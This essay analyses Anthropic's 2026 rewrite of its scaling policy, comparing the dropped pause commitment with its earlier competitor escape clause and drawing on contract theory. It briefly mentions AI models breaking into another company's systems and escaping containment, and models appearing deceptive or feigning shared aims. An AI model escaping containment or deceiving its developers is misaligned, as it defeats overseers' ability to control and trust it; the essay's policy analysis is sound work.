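The change to the replication checkpoint looks fairly principled. When Anthropic made it in October 2024, it reported that models under its ordinary safeguards had not yet reached potentially harmful thresholds, so the old wording was probably not about to constrain it. Some observers thought that models were near the checkpoint by the following May, when they could do software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. By then Anthropic had activated the ASL-3 safeguards because of the weapons threshold, so the old rule would have led to much the same protections at about the same time. The revision also tightened the policy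 in some ways as it loosened it in others, adding the AI research threshold and putting the burden of proof on staff. The main weakness in the case for principle is that Anthropic never explained what it had learned about replication that changed its mind.

The removal of AI R&D-4 is weak evidence of a principled change. Anthropic was already struggling to rule the threshold out, and nine months later it expected AI to double its overall rate of progress, so a model would very probably have met the old wording in the meantime. Anthropic had mentioned the difficulty publicly before the rewrite, when it launched Opus 4.5, but only because models were already close. It had also complained that AI R&D-4 took subjective judgment to assess, yet it admits in the changelog for version 3.4 that the new threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". By then it had revised the new threshold twice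 in five months.

Version 3.4 also says that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding safeguards. AI R&D-4 was an earlier threshold with such safeguards. Anthropic was already writing the reports that AI R&D-4 called for, so keeping it would have added little burden. That makes a selfish motive for removing it less likely, but also makes the removal harder to justify. The company could have settled much of the doubt by stating in each Risk Report, for a year or so, whether its models would have met the old wording as well as the new.

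## Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment, tested against its earlier escape clause

When Anthropic rewrote its policy on 24 February 2026, it removed AI R&D-4 and, more importantly, the policy's best-known promise, to stop scaling if its safeguards fell behind. Since October 2024, a footnote had described when Anthropic might relax its safeguards because of a careless competitor, so readers can compare what the company did with what it had said it might do.

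### The promise to pause

Anthropic (2023) announced its first Responsible Scaling Policy as "a series of technical and organizational protocols", but the policy itself was more forceful. In a sentence quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it became able to scale faster than it could follow its own safety procedures.

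Read literally, "and/or" would let a company keep this promise by delaying a release while it trained something more capable. Version 2.2 stated more clearly that Anthropic would stop training any model that had become as capable as one needing ASL-3 security, unless that security was in place. Anthropic could continue training before its protections against customer misuse were ready. It also promised to rehearse such a pause and to warn people inside the company that one might happen.

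These instructions covered only ASL-3, which Anthropic activated in May 2025. Anthropic had not yet written the safeguards for the next level or a procedure for stopping without them. By 2026, the promise to pause at that next level was the part that still mattered, but it had the fewest details. It came from a general sentence at the start of version 2.0, where Anthropic called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Anthropic kept that sentence in versions 2.1 and 2.2.

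Readers had little reason to expect a pause. In version 2.2, Anthropic called the required safeguards "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning" and expected that it would rarely have to withdraw a model or delete its weights.

### From an extreme emergency to footnote 17

Under Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy, the company might loosen its own restrictions in an "extreme emergency". GovAI quotes Anthropic's example, in which "a clearly bad actor" was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely and imminent unless somebody stopped it, and AI would help with the defense. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, which compares company policies with government guidance, called this "a narrow case" and noted that the policy mentioned communicating with governments only in this case.

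Like self-defense, the exception allowed Anthropic to take a risk because it might prevent a disaster that someone else was about to cause. An ordinary commercial rival would hardly have fit that description.

In version 2.0 Anthropic replaced this with footnote 17, which rested on a different argument. The footnote applied if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was "on track to imminently pass" one, without safeguards equivalent to Anthropic's, and its actions posed a serious risk to the world. It no longer required a bad actor or an imminent catastrophe. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would add little to a danger somebody else was already creating, so it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards".

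If Anthropic did this, it would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. The footnote named no judge, so Anthropic would decide whether the event had happened.

Anthropic's changelog describes the most notable changes in version 2.0 under eleven headings, none of which mentions this broadening of the exception. Someone who had read version 1.0 and then relied on the changelog would have believed that only an emergency could loosen the policy.

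Anthropic attached the footnote to the sentence about who approves changes to the policy, not to the rules on pausing. A reader could therefore take it either as a separate permission or as an example of a change the company might make. The second reading helps Anthropic's case a little, because the company had told readers what kind of event might lead it to amend the policy. But the example came with two duties, and if Anthropic cites the example in its defense, it should expect questions about those duties too.

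### What version 3.0 removed and added

In version 3.0, Anthropic deleted the sentence about not training or deploying dangerous models, the rules for pausing, and footnote 17. It also dropped its promises to rehearse a pause and to notify the US government when a model needed more than the basic safeguards. It did not lower any safeguard already in place, and it promised to keep its ASL-3 protections whatever competitors did. GovAI points out that it is unclear from the new policy whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to keep that promise.

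In version 3.0, Anthropic split what remained of the old requirements into two columns, one for what it plans to do alone and one for what it recommends to the whole industry. Under version 2.2, for example, a model that dramatically accelerated AI research would have needed security strong enough to resist state-backed thieves. Version 3.0 recommends that level of security to the industry. Anthropic itself plans to do ambitious security research, but doesn't promise to reach any particular level.

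Anthropic added two regular publications. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for improving the company's safeguards. These goals are "not hard commitments", though Anthropic will try not to weaken one merely because it is failing to meet it. In the Risk Reports, which come out every three to six months, Anthropic must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks.

If Anthropic thinks the industry's overall risk is high and decides to go ahead partly because other companies' models pose that risk anyway, its Risk Report must also compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with competitors' and describe what the company has done to encourage regulation. If this argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

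In Appendix A, Anthropic also made three promises that depend on its competitors. It defines a "highly capable" model as one that has reached Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research.

| Scenario | Evidence required | Anthropic's promise | Will it delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic leads | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
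| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or soon to have one, can make a strong argument for safety | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it matches them |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

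GovAI describes this as a change of baseline. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and might lower them if a competitor was careless. Now it starts from weaker ones and will raise them if it has a clear lead or its competitors are careful.

The two arrangements differ a great deal when there are several competitors or little evidence about them, because uncertainty used to count in favor of keeping the safeguards and now counts in favor of going ahead without stronger ones. Suppose six competitors each have an independent 30 percent chance of being careless. The chance that all six are careful is 0.7^6, or about 12 percent. If Anthropic has only an 80 percent chance of getting strong evidence about each careful one, the chance that it can confirm the whole group falls to 0.56^6, or about 3 percent. With only two competitors near the threshold, it would be 31 percent.

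Anthropic's promise to delay when it leads is also limited in duration, because it applies only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. A three-month lead would therefore allow a delay of at most about three months. That may be a sensible use of a lead, but it would not have been long enough for the security work that Karnofsky thought might require a pause of years.

Karnofsky regards these promises as a signal of Anthropic's intentions, not a robust way to solve a coordination problem, because a company can learn so little about its competitors' safeguards. He believes the promises could do a lot to prevent a race to the bottom if every major company behaved as he thinks Anthropic would and offered the others evidence of its safety. But if each company waits for the others' evidence, they could all go ahead without breaking a promise.

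### Comparing the clause with the change

| | Footnote 17 | The change in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A competitor has passed a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards | None, though Anthropic expected a similar one |
| Reason | Anthropic would add little to the risk | A careful company that paused alone could leave the world less safe |
| Response | Anthropic might lower its required safeguards | Anthropic withdrew the pause commitment and made stronger future safeguards recommendations |
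| Acknowledging risk | Required if Anthropic lowers its safeguards | Required in Risk Reports when Anthropic thinks a model poses significant risk |
| Persuading government | Anthropic must invest significantly | Anthropic must describe its efforts in some Risk Reports |

Version 3.0 describes a scenario in which one developer pauses to improve its safeguards while others keep training and deploying models without strong ones. The least careful companies would then set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admits that this situation "has not yet arisen", but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

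The admission differs slightly from a statement that the event in footnote 17 had not happened. In the version 3.0 scenario, somebody has paused. Footnote 17 required only that a competitor pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, which could have happened while everyone, including Anthropic, continued at full speed. A critic of the industry might argue that it had happened by February 2026, since several companies had no published framework.

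However, Anthropic did not make that argument, which would have been awkward. The footnote required a serious risk to the world, and Karnofsky wrote when the new policy came out that he did not think the catastrophic risk from current AI systems was high. The fairest conclusion is that Anthropic neither found nor claimed that the event had occurred.

The clause also assumed that another company had crossed the threshold first or was about to. If a competitor is already selling a model that helps people build weapons, a second such model may add little. A company that crosses the threshold before everyone else can't make this argument. Mowshowitz makes this point when he complains that Anthropic is now willing to reach dangerous thresholds first, which footnote 17 gave readers no reason to expect.

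It is harder to say whether Anthropic's response went further than the clause allowed. Anthropic had committed to pause if it lacked the required safeguards, so lowering those requirements far enough would have made any pause unnecessary. The clause therefore already gave Anthropic, in effect, a way to cancel the pause, but only where a competitor had crossed a threshold or was about to. In version 3.0, Anthropic removed the pause commitment for every future threshold. That change was less drastic in one respect, because it left Anthropic's current protections in place, and the clause might have let the company weaken them.

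Anthropic did not owe either duty, because it amended the policy instead of using the clause, but it partly performed them. It said publicly that it could no longer make a strong argument that its models posed little biological risk, or that they posed a high one. This was candid, but Anthropic did not acknowledge that AI had become seriously dangerous. Doing so would have contradicted what the company believed.

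Anthropic planned to publish proposals for a "regulatory ladder", rules that become stricter as the risks grow. GovAI thought Anthropic was advocating for regulation less than its own reasoning implied it should. If only collective action can make AI safe, a company that gives up acting alone has even more reason to campaign for regulation. Version 3.0 replaced the earlier duty to invest in that campaign, which would have been useful here, with a duty to describe whatever the company had done.

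### The reasons Anthropic gave

In its announcement, Anthropic gave three reasons for restructuring the policy. Its tests had left it in a "zone of ambiguity", where it couldn't show whether a model was safe or dangerous, and this weakened the public case for action. The political climate had turned against regulation. And the safeguards for more capable models would be very hard for one company to achieve alone.

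None of these reasons is the event described in footnote 17. The clause doesn't mention ambiguous tests, and it assumed that someone could tell when a competitor had passed a threshold. The political reason almost reverses the clause. Anthropic had said that if it lowered its safeguards, it would work hard to get the government to act, and in 2026 it cited the government's failure to act as a reason for changing the policy.

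The difficulty of the safeguards comes closer to fitting the escape clause, but Anthropic seems to have anticipated it less clearly than the announcement suggests. Anthropic wrote that it had recognized from the start that some later safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible to achieve alone, and that it had hoped governments would help by then. Its staff may have thought so, but as late as May 2025 the published policy described the required safeguards as achievable, including security against state-backed thieves for the most advanced research models.

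Anthropic's example also makes its case look a little stronger than it is. The company cited a report by RAND, a research organization, which found that SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels, was "currently not possible". According to GovAI, Anthropic's next standard corresponded to SL4, one level lower. The old policy did warn that the most advanced models might need more than SL4, so SL5 was relevant, but the RAND finding doesn't show that SL4 was impossible.

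To its credit, Anthropic acknowledged that it had an easier option. Because it had never defined the safeguards for the next levels, it could have defined them loosely enough to comply. It rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. A company interested only in appearances might well have chosen it, since few people would have noticed.

Anthropic emphasized competition more in its comments to the press. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* (2026) reports that the company blamed the change on "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He denied that the change was a U-turn.

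The timing also raised suspicion, because that same week the US Defense Secretary had given Anthropic a deadline in a dispute over safeguards, with a $200 million contract at stake. Firstpost cites an unnamed source who denied any connection. An anonymous denial is weak evidence by itself, but Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, says that staff were discussing something like the new policy in January 2025 and that many had been able to see drafts for at least three months. The dispute can't have prompted a plan that old, though it could have affected the choice of week.

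Karnofsky's account differs from the company's. He says he mainly wanted to correct flaws in the policy's design. He says a high level of current risk did not prompt the change, and neither did a sudden realization about regulation, since it had been clear for some time that strong regulation was unlikely. He thinks the best targets are ambitious but achievable, like the goal of making models hard to trick into helping with weapons, which got many departments to cooperate. The goals for the next level, he says, were so daunting that staff could only gamble on long shots or make small improvements and hope the requirement would not apply soon.

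A company learns this kind of thing by trying to follow a policy, so it is a good candidate for a principled reason to change course. It also fits the timing better than the political explanation does. If the bad news about regulation was old, it can explain why the pause commitment looked unwise, but not why Anthropic dropped it in February 2026.

Karnofsky weakens his own case by admitting that when he first promoted scaling policies in 2023, he already thought no company could protect its models from state-backed thieves if powerful AI arrived very soon. He supported the goal anyway, expecting to "figure something out" if AI moved fast and regulation did not follow, which is almost exactly what happened. If Anthropic had said publicly that it would reconsider its security commitments in those circumstances, the revision would have closely matched that statement. Karnofsky's private expectation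 shows that at least one of the policy's architects had foreseen the problem, but the public had no way of knowing this.

### Revising early or waiting for the event

Anthropic could have kept the old policy and used footnote 17 when needed. Karnofsky concedes that this would not obviously have been wrong, but he had several reasons for acting sooner. The old requirements were distorting the company's work every day. Staff would have had two incompatible plans, the old safeguards and the new Roadmap, without knowing which to follow. A last-minute change would also have looked worse than a considered revision, and he thought the need for one might come soon.

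He was right about the last point. On 10 November 2026, 259 days after the rewrite, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. The old AI R&D-5 threshold used a different baseline. It required two average years of 2018–2024 progress in a single year, or roughly a thousandfold increase in effective computing power, so outsiders can't be sure Anthropic would have met it. If so, the company would have had to strengthen its security greatly, pause, or use the escape clause within the year.

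Anthropic revised the rule before any launch depended on it, which is better than finding a flaw just before one. But its leaders already saw a reasonable chance of crossing such a threshold within two years, so they could see how the rule might constrain them. They also avoided the situation from which outsiders would have learned the most. To use footnote 17 in November, Anthropic would have had to identify a careless competitor and admit how dangerous AI, including its own, had become, just as it prepared to sell shares to the public.

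Karnofsky doubts that using the clause would have done any good. He thinks the evidence of danger would have been too ambiguous to persuade anyone, let alone cause the public alarm that many people imagine. He also thinks other companies would have learned that they could scrap a commitment once it became inconvenient, and that nobody would care. He makes a similar argument against pausing alone, which he thought would make Anthropic look deluded and encourage its competitors.

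OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026 is a partial test of these predictions. Karnofsky had written that he did not believe any leading company would slow down significantly because of a policy like this. Six months later OpenAI slowed down, partly in line with its own framework, and it doesn't seem to have looked deluded. However, it was responding to models that had broken into another company's systems, which is much easier to explain than an inconclusive biology test, and a two-week pause may not be what he meant by significant. His argument about ambiguous evidence still holds, but his general pessimism about companies slowing down seems somewhat excessive.

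GovAI also prefers the early revision. It says Anthropic could pause and fall behind, use the escape clause, or drop the commitment and explain why. It objects that the clause would have given Anthropic an incentive to argue that its own models added little risk, even if they added a lot. That is true, but the new policy has the same problem. Anthropic can still justify going ahead by pointing to the risk from other companies' models, although it must now set out the comparison and, if the argument is important enough, get approval from the board and the Trust.

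In the spring of 2025, when Karnofsky was already pushing for the change, Anthropic could have announced that it was reconsidering the pause commitment and said what would settle the question, such as whether federal legislation appeared by a certain date or whether its engineers could show that a certain level of security was feasible. It revised the policy twice that spring without mentioning any of this. Such a notice would have taken little effort and would have made the eventual change much easier to believe.

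### What people thought Anthropic had promised

Oliver Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Ulysses sailing past the Sirens. Some also told him they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers. At most, he says, they told him the policy would change as the company learned what worked. He does not recall anyone saying it depended on other companies adopting similar rules.

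In a public exchange, a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a senior employee, replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic could not have read the policy. Hubinger now says he meant only that the policy stated where the lines were, not that they would never move. His words can be read that way, though Mowshowitz doesn't accept that reading, and someone following the exchange could understandably have thought the pause was firm.

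Thomas accepts much of the criticism. He thinks the first policy and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 made the commitments sound more ironclad than they were. He calls this poor judgment and counts himself among those at fault. He also points out that no version of the policy defined "commitment" or explained what would follow from breaking one. Karnofsky agrees that Anthropic was responsible for the impression, although Habryka and Thomas both say that Karnofsky himself was always clear about the limits.

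Habryka's reports of private conversations are easier to believe now that an insider has conceded this much. They matter because people acted on what they had heard. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic gained goodwill and recruits from a promise people thought was firm, and that it should be trusted less even if dropping the promise was right. He says almost nobody wanted Anthropic to keep its word just for the sake of it. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it.

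GovAI, by contrast, concludes that footnote 17 made all the old commitments "conditional in principle". It also accepts that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct it.

GovAI is right that the commitments were conditional, but footnote 17 made them conditional on only one kind of event. A tenant whose lease lets them leave early if the building floods can't use that clause to leave in dry weather because floods are becoming more common. Likewise, Anthropic was still bound by its commitments as long as the event in footnote 17 had not occurred, unless it used its general right to amend the policy.

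### Whether the clause foresaw the reversal

The best argument that Anthropic foresaw the reversal begins with the dates. It published a concern about reckless competitors in 2023 and broadened it in 2024, sixteen months before acting on it. The 2026 policy relies on much the same idea, that one company's restraint does little good if others don't show it too. The footnote was attached to the rules for changing the policy, where a company might put a warning about a future change. Anthropic then made the change openly, admitted that the situation it feared had not arisen, and left its existing safeguards in place. If revising the policy takes a year and the threshold may be less than two years away, a company can't wait for the situation it fears before it starts revising.

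However, the clause already let Anthropic respond when the event came, so the company did not need a year's notice. The clause covered a company that followed a careless competitor over a threshold, not one that might get there first. It allowed lower safeguards in return for an admission and a lobbying campaign, but Anthropic took a broader exemption with weaker versions of both duties. In its announcement, Anthropic mostly cited tests, politics and feasibility. The clause was also in a footnote, while the promise it qualified was at the front of the document, and employees repeated that promise to their critics.

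For most of the change, the stronger case is that the escape clause did not cover it. The clause did anticipate the kind of worry about competitors that Anthropic cited in 2026, so Anthropic did not invent that worry then. But Anthropic needed its right to amend the policy in order to remove the pause for every threshold, in advance and regardless of who reached it first. Mowshowitz describes the old clause as glass to break in an emergency. Anthropic amended the policy without invoking that clause, partly because it feared future emergencies.

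### Appendix A since November 2026

The November announcement is also relevant to the promises that replaced the pause, which remain in version 3.4. By announcing that it had met the threshold, Anthropic implied that it has either developed a highly capable model or probably soon will. Two of the three scenarios in Appendix A may therefore apply to the company for the first time.

Anthropic's promise to delay while it leads probably doesn't bind it yet. The promise applies only if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, and that evidence would be hard to find because OpenAI's Astra is already rated Critical for its cybersecurity skills. That rating concerns a different ability, but it hardly suggests that OpenAI is far behind.

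The scenario in which competitors are careful looks no closer. Anthropic would need strong evidence that every company near the threshold could make a strong argument for safety. OpenAI began to require structured safety arguments after its containment failures in July and September, and it might eventually qualify if those arguments prove strong. But one careless company near the threshold would still release Anthropic from this promise.

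The remaining case is a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, or is careful but can't prove it. This is probably the most likely situation, and Appendix A doesn't require Anthropic to delay anything in that case.

The promise to match better safeguards is the most likely to have practical effects. It could apply to OpenAI's system for automatically stopping a training job that reaches the internet, if that system is significantly better than what Anthropic has and would cost Anthropic no more, but only Anthropic can make that comparison. Appendix A does not require Anthropic to announce when it thinks a scenario applies, whereas footnote 17 would have required it to acknowledge the risk publicly if it lowered its safeguards.

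In April, Anthropic added a sentence to the appendix saying it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. This committed it to thinking about a pause, which it could do without telling anyone. An early occasion to consider one came in August, when OpenAI slowed down and Anthropic did not.

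## When reasons given only afterwards can still be principled

Comparing Anthropic's reversal with footnote 17 assumes that the company could have written a footnote that covered the reversal in advance. The main objection to judging labs by their stated conditions is that writing such a footnote is often impossible, because a lab cannot list every event that ought to change its mind. Outsiders who distrust any change that wasn't covered by a stated condition will therefore end up distrusting labs for learning something unexpected.

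Labs might also respond to this distrust with worse policies. A lab that expects blame for changes that its stated conditions don't cover can write conditions vague enough to cover everything, but these tell outsiders very little. Or it can keep following a rule its staff know is useless, which takes up time they could spend on better precautions.

### Contracts that leave things out

Economists have studied much the same problem in business contracts. People drawing up a contract often cannot specify everything that might matter. Moore and Hart (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, ask whether the parties can fill the gaps by agreeing on a procedure for revising the terms. They find that this works only within severe limits, because the parties can always scrap the contract and negotiate a new one.

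A scaling policy is even easier to replace than a contract between two companies, because the companies need each other's consent, while a lab can usually replace its own policy without outside consent.

In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) describes a power plant built next to a coal mine. A long contract fixes the quantity, quality and price of the coal. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters. High-ash coal is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn, and the contract may allow the mine to supply it. The plant has no good alternative supplier, so the mine's owner can demand a high price for switching to cleaner coal.

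For Hart, the important question about such a contract is who has the right to decide what it leaves out. The plant's owner could not have predicted the trouble with ash, but could have predicted that something would come up and that the mine's owner would then be in charge. Similarly, people who rely on a lab's policy can't list the surprises, but they can see that the lab will usually decide what to do about them.

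The plant's owner could solve the problem by buying the mine. A lab could take the less drastic step of agreeing to hand over certain decisions if certain events occur. Hart cites research by Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg finding that venture capital investors often gain control of a start-up's board or votes if its earnings or net worth fall below an agreed level. These clauses specify who will be in charge but not what they should do. A lab could similarly promise that if one of its models escaped, an outside panel would have to approve any loosening of the lab's safety rules during the following year. To make that promise, the lab needs to foresee only that a model might escape.

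Giving up control can discourage new ideas. Hart points out that a mine manager who needs somebody else's permission to try an idea has less reason to think of one. Safety staff might likewise stop proposing better rules if an outside panel kept rejecting their proposals.

A longer policy may have just as many gaps where they matter. Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argued that American contracts with private prisons covered food, hygiene, health care and education in some detail, but left significant gaps on the guards' use of force and the quality of staff. A prison company could therefore save money by hiring cheap, unqualified guards without breaking its contract.

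### Naming the consequence and leaving the cause open

Maskin and Tirole (1999) give the best reply to the objection in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*. They argue that people who cannot foresee events can still write a contract about the payoffs and fill in the physical details when they learn them. The plant and the mine could agree in advance to trade whichever kind of coal gave the best result, given its value to the plant and its cost to the mine, even if neither had thought of ash. They would need some idea of how likely the various payoffs are and, in the simplest version of the argument, the ability to commit not to renegotiate.

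A lab can similarly promise to replace one of its safety tests if outside researchers plant dangerous behavior in ten models and the test misses more than three of them. That condition covers causes of failure that nobody has imagined. The objection from unforeseeable events is therefore weaker than it looks, because a lab often needs to foresee only the kind of harm.

Somebody still has to report the consequences truthfully. Maskin and Tirole's solution, as Hart describes it, is to let the other party challenge the report. Suppose the mine's manager claims that clean coal costs her 16 a ton to produce, and the plant's owner believes it costs 10. If the owner challenges her, she pays a large fine to a third party and then decides whether to sell at 13, halfway between the two figures. If her cost is 10, she will gain by selling, which shows that she lied, and the owner receives the fine.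 If her cost is 16, she will refuse to sell, and the owner must pay a fine for the false challenge. Both can work this out beforehand, so the manager tells the truth and the owner has no reason to challenge her.

Hart doesn't know of anyone who has used such a mechanism, and he concludes that people are less rational than the theory requires. Applying it to AI labs raises a more basic problem, because Maskin and Tirole assume that both parties learn what has happened, even if they can't prove it in court. The plant's owner knows the mine's costs well enough to challenge a false figure, but outsiders often don't know how dangerous a lab's model is.

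A condition about consequences can also be too general. "We will change this rule if it does more harm than good" covers every possible surprise, but a lab could also use it to excuse any change. Useful conditions name a specific consequence and leave its cause open.

Parties can also prepare for surprises by agreeing on principles. *Overcoming contractual incompleteness* (Frydlinger and Hart, 2023) gives the example of a health authority that pays a group of doctors to look after hospital patients. Fewer family doctors then care for their own patients in the hospital, which the contract did not provide for, so the hospital doctors have more work. The hospital doctors think the authority should pay for extra staff, and the authority thinks it owes them nothing. Both may be sincere, because each has a self-serving idea of what is reasonable.

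Frydlinger and Hart suggest writing principles such as loyalty and equity into the contract, so that each side gives more weight to the other's interests when something unexpected happens. In their model, if both sides are completely selfish, the authority offers none of the concession and the doctors expect all of it. In an example where each side gives the other's interests a weight of 0.4 and its own 0.6, the authority offers 31 percent and the doctors expect 69 percent, so they still disagree, but by much less.

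A lab could borrow this idea by publishing the purpose of each rule and promising that any replacement will serve that purpose at least as well. Readers could then judge an unforeseen change against what the lab had written earlier. This would probably help less than it does between a hospital and its doctors, who talk regularly and can put pressure on each other.

### When a rigid promise is worth making

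Karnofsky objects to rigid promises in general. A firm commitment makes it harder for a company to do the wrong thing later if it predicted the future well, but can make it harder to do the right thing if it predicted badly. Staff may work on a precaution that no longer helps safety much, or satisfy the wording of a rule they think is unreasonable and ignore its purpose. He concludes that a company should commit less firmly when it is less sure how to word a good commitment.

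A model by Hart and John Moore shows when this is right. A buyer wants something worth 20 to him. It usually costs the seller 10 to make, but sometimes 16. A rigid contract sets the price at 10, so no sale takes place when the cost is 16. A flexible contract lets the buyer choose any price from 10 to 16 once both of them know the cost.

The flexible contract has the advantage that a sale always takes place. But when the cost is 10 and the buyer pays only 10, the seller resents not getting the 16 that the contract allowed, and cuts corners. Suppose the buyer loses 3 as a result, half the difference between the two prices. He then earns 7 when the cost is low and 4 when it is high, whereas under the rigid contract he earns 10 when the cost is low and nothing when it is high.

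| Chance of the high cost | Buyer's average gain, rigid contract | Buyer's average gain, flexible contract |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| 43% | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| 60% | 4.0 | 5.2 |

On these figures, the rigid contract is better if the awkward case has less than about a 43 percent chance of happening. Karnofsky's argument is therefore strongest for rules that depend on things that change quickly, such as how to test a new model, and weaker for rules that depend on things people have known about for years.

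Ernst Fehr, Hart and Christian Zehnder tested a version of this with students. Buyers often chose the rigid contract and earned more from it, and sellers seldom lowered quality under it. In a later experiment, the buyer could tell the seller beforehand how he planned to set the price in each case. These messages made the flexible contract work better but did not remove the trade-off.

A lab could publish a message of this kind, which is close to a stated condition without a binding promise. In February 2026 Karnofsky mentioned having a private document describing the circumstances in which he thought a company should pause alone. He did not want to turn it into a commitment because he doubted he could word one well enough. But Anthropic could publish such a document, with a date and a note on how confident its staff were, and remain free to do something else. His objection is a good reason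 to avoid some binding promises, but not to keep quiet about what would change the company's mind. He could fairly reply that readers treated the old scaling policy as more binding than he had intended, and might do the same with this document.

### What a late reason needs

Some changes will still come as a surprise to everyone, including the lab. Suppose a lab has promised to publish recordings of the activity inside each of its models, so that outside researchers can study how the models work. In March, mathematicians at a university show that anyone with ten thousand of these recordings can build a working copy of the model. The lab stops publishing them and posts this:

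> We promised to publish these recordings, and nothing in our policy allowed us to stop. Until last week's paper, we did not know that anyone could use them to copy a model. Researchers can still study the recordings under supervision at three universities. We will resume publication if two outside teams spend six months trying to copy a model from recordings in our new format, and both fail.

Now suppose there was no discovery, and the lab stops publishing the recordings with this explanation:

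> Publishing recordings was always just one part of our commitment to openness. As competition increases, we are moving to a more flexible approach that will serve researchers better.

The mathematicians' result is new, it has a date, and it came from outside the lab. Other experts can say whether it surprised them. Competition is a weaker reason, because the lab already had competitors when it made the promise and could have listed them as a reason to stop. Poor prospects for regulation, one of the reasons Anthropic gave in 2026, have the same weakness.

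Outsiders should also look for earlier warnings. If a researcher had described the copying problem at a workshop two years before, with people from the lab present, the lab could have planned for it. Even without a warning, the lab could have done what Maskin and Tirole suggest and promised to stop publishing anything that let others copy a model. A condition that describes consequences can cover almost any new fact, so a late reason usually deserves a little less credit than a lab would like.

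A lab that admits its policy didn't cover a change gives up the claim that it was only doing what it had always said it would. An insincere lab could easily write the same admission. But the admission also lets readers count such changes, and one in five years is easier to forgive than five in one year.

The promise to resume is the most useful part of the statement, because it makes the lab's reason testable. If the lab stopped because of the copying problem, it should start again once the problem is solved. If it instead wanted to hide its methods from competitors, it will be tempted to delay the trial or find fault with the new format. Outsiders should therefore hold back much of the credit until the six months are over. They can already see that the lab kept as much of its old promise as the discovery allowed, by giving researchers supervised access, whereas the second lab ended the whole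 program for a reason that didn't require it.

### Conditions written in hindsight

If a lab never published a condition, outsiders can ask what it would have written years ago if asked. One proposal is for companies to adopt "retroactive" if-then commitments and behave as if they had made them several years earlier. A commitment written in 2020, for example, might have required a pause in AI development if models showed what looked like deceptive behavior, or pretended to share their developers' aims. According to the proposal, models have now done such things or come close, so companies should pause until safety researchers agree on what precautions are needed and those precautions are in place. On this view, it doesn't matter much whether a model fully reached each milestone, because companies should pause when a system looks as if it might be dangerous.

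The proposal addresses a real unfairness. A lab that published nothing can't break a published promise, so it may escape criticism that a more open competitor receives. People also get used to gradual change, so behavior that would have alarmed almost everyone in 2020 may seem normal to someone who has watched it develop one model at a time.

However, someone who states a condition afterwards already knows what has happened. Even without being dishonest, people who want a pause will tend to remember the milestones that models have passed, while people who work at a lab will tend to remember those that models haven't. Uhlmann and Cohen's participants did something similar when they chose hiring criteria after reading about the candidates.

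People in 2020 might also have chosen milestones that now look harmless, such as a model that could hold a convincing conversation or write a working program. A list written in 2026 will probably leave those out. The example about behavior that "looks like" deception is also vague, since chatbots were already stating falsehoods confidently in 2020. Nobody knows what response people would have chosen then. They might have asked for a pause or more tests, or added an escape clause about competitors.

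A retroactive condition is better evidence when it relies on documents from the time, such as research papers, interviews, internal emails and other labs' policies. These can show what people were worried about, and a critic can't rewrite them. If a lab's own chief scientist admits that in 2020 they would have promised to stop at this point, that also deserves more weight than the same claim from a longtime critic, because it goes against the lab's interest.

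### How audiences treat new information

If people punished every change of course, labs would have good reason to fear being honest about what they had learned. Political scientists have used invented stories about presidents to test whether people punish leaders for changing course. "Audience cost" is their term for the support a leader loses by making a public threat and then backing down.

*Backing Out or Backing In?*, by Levy, McKoy and colleagues, reports the largest experiment of this kind described here. In the summer of 2014 they recruited 2,226 people online and told them that one country had invaded another. The president either threatened to send troops or said that the United States would stay out, and then either kept to this or did the opposite. When the president changed course, some participants also read that he had received new information about the country's interest and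 that military experts agreed with the new decision.

| What the president said | What the president did | New information | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would stay out | Stayed out | No | 51% |
| Would send troops | Stayed out | No | 29% |
| Would send troops | Stayed out | Yes | 65% |
| Would send troops | Sent troops | No | 53% |
| Would stay out | Sent troops | No | 41% |
| Would stay out | Sent troops | Yes | 51% |

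Backing down from the threat without giving a reason made the president 22 points less popular than staying out all along. When he gave new information as the reason, he was 14 points more popular than if he had never made the threat. Breaking the promise to stay out lowered his popularity by 12 points, but giving new information as the reason removed nearly all of that loss.

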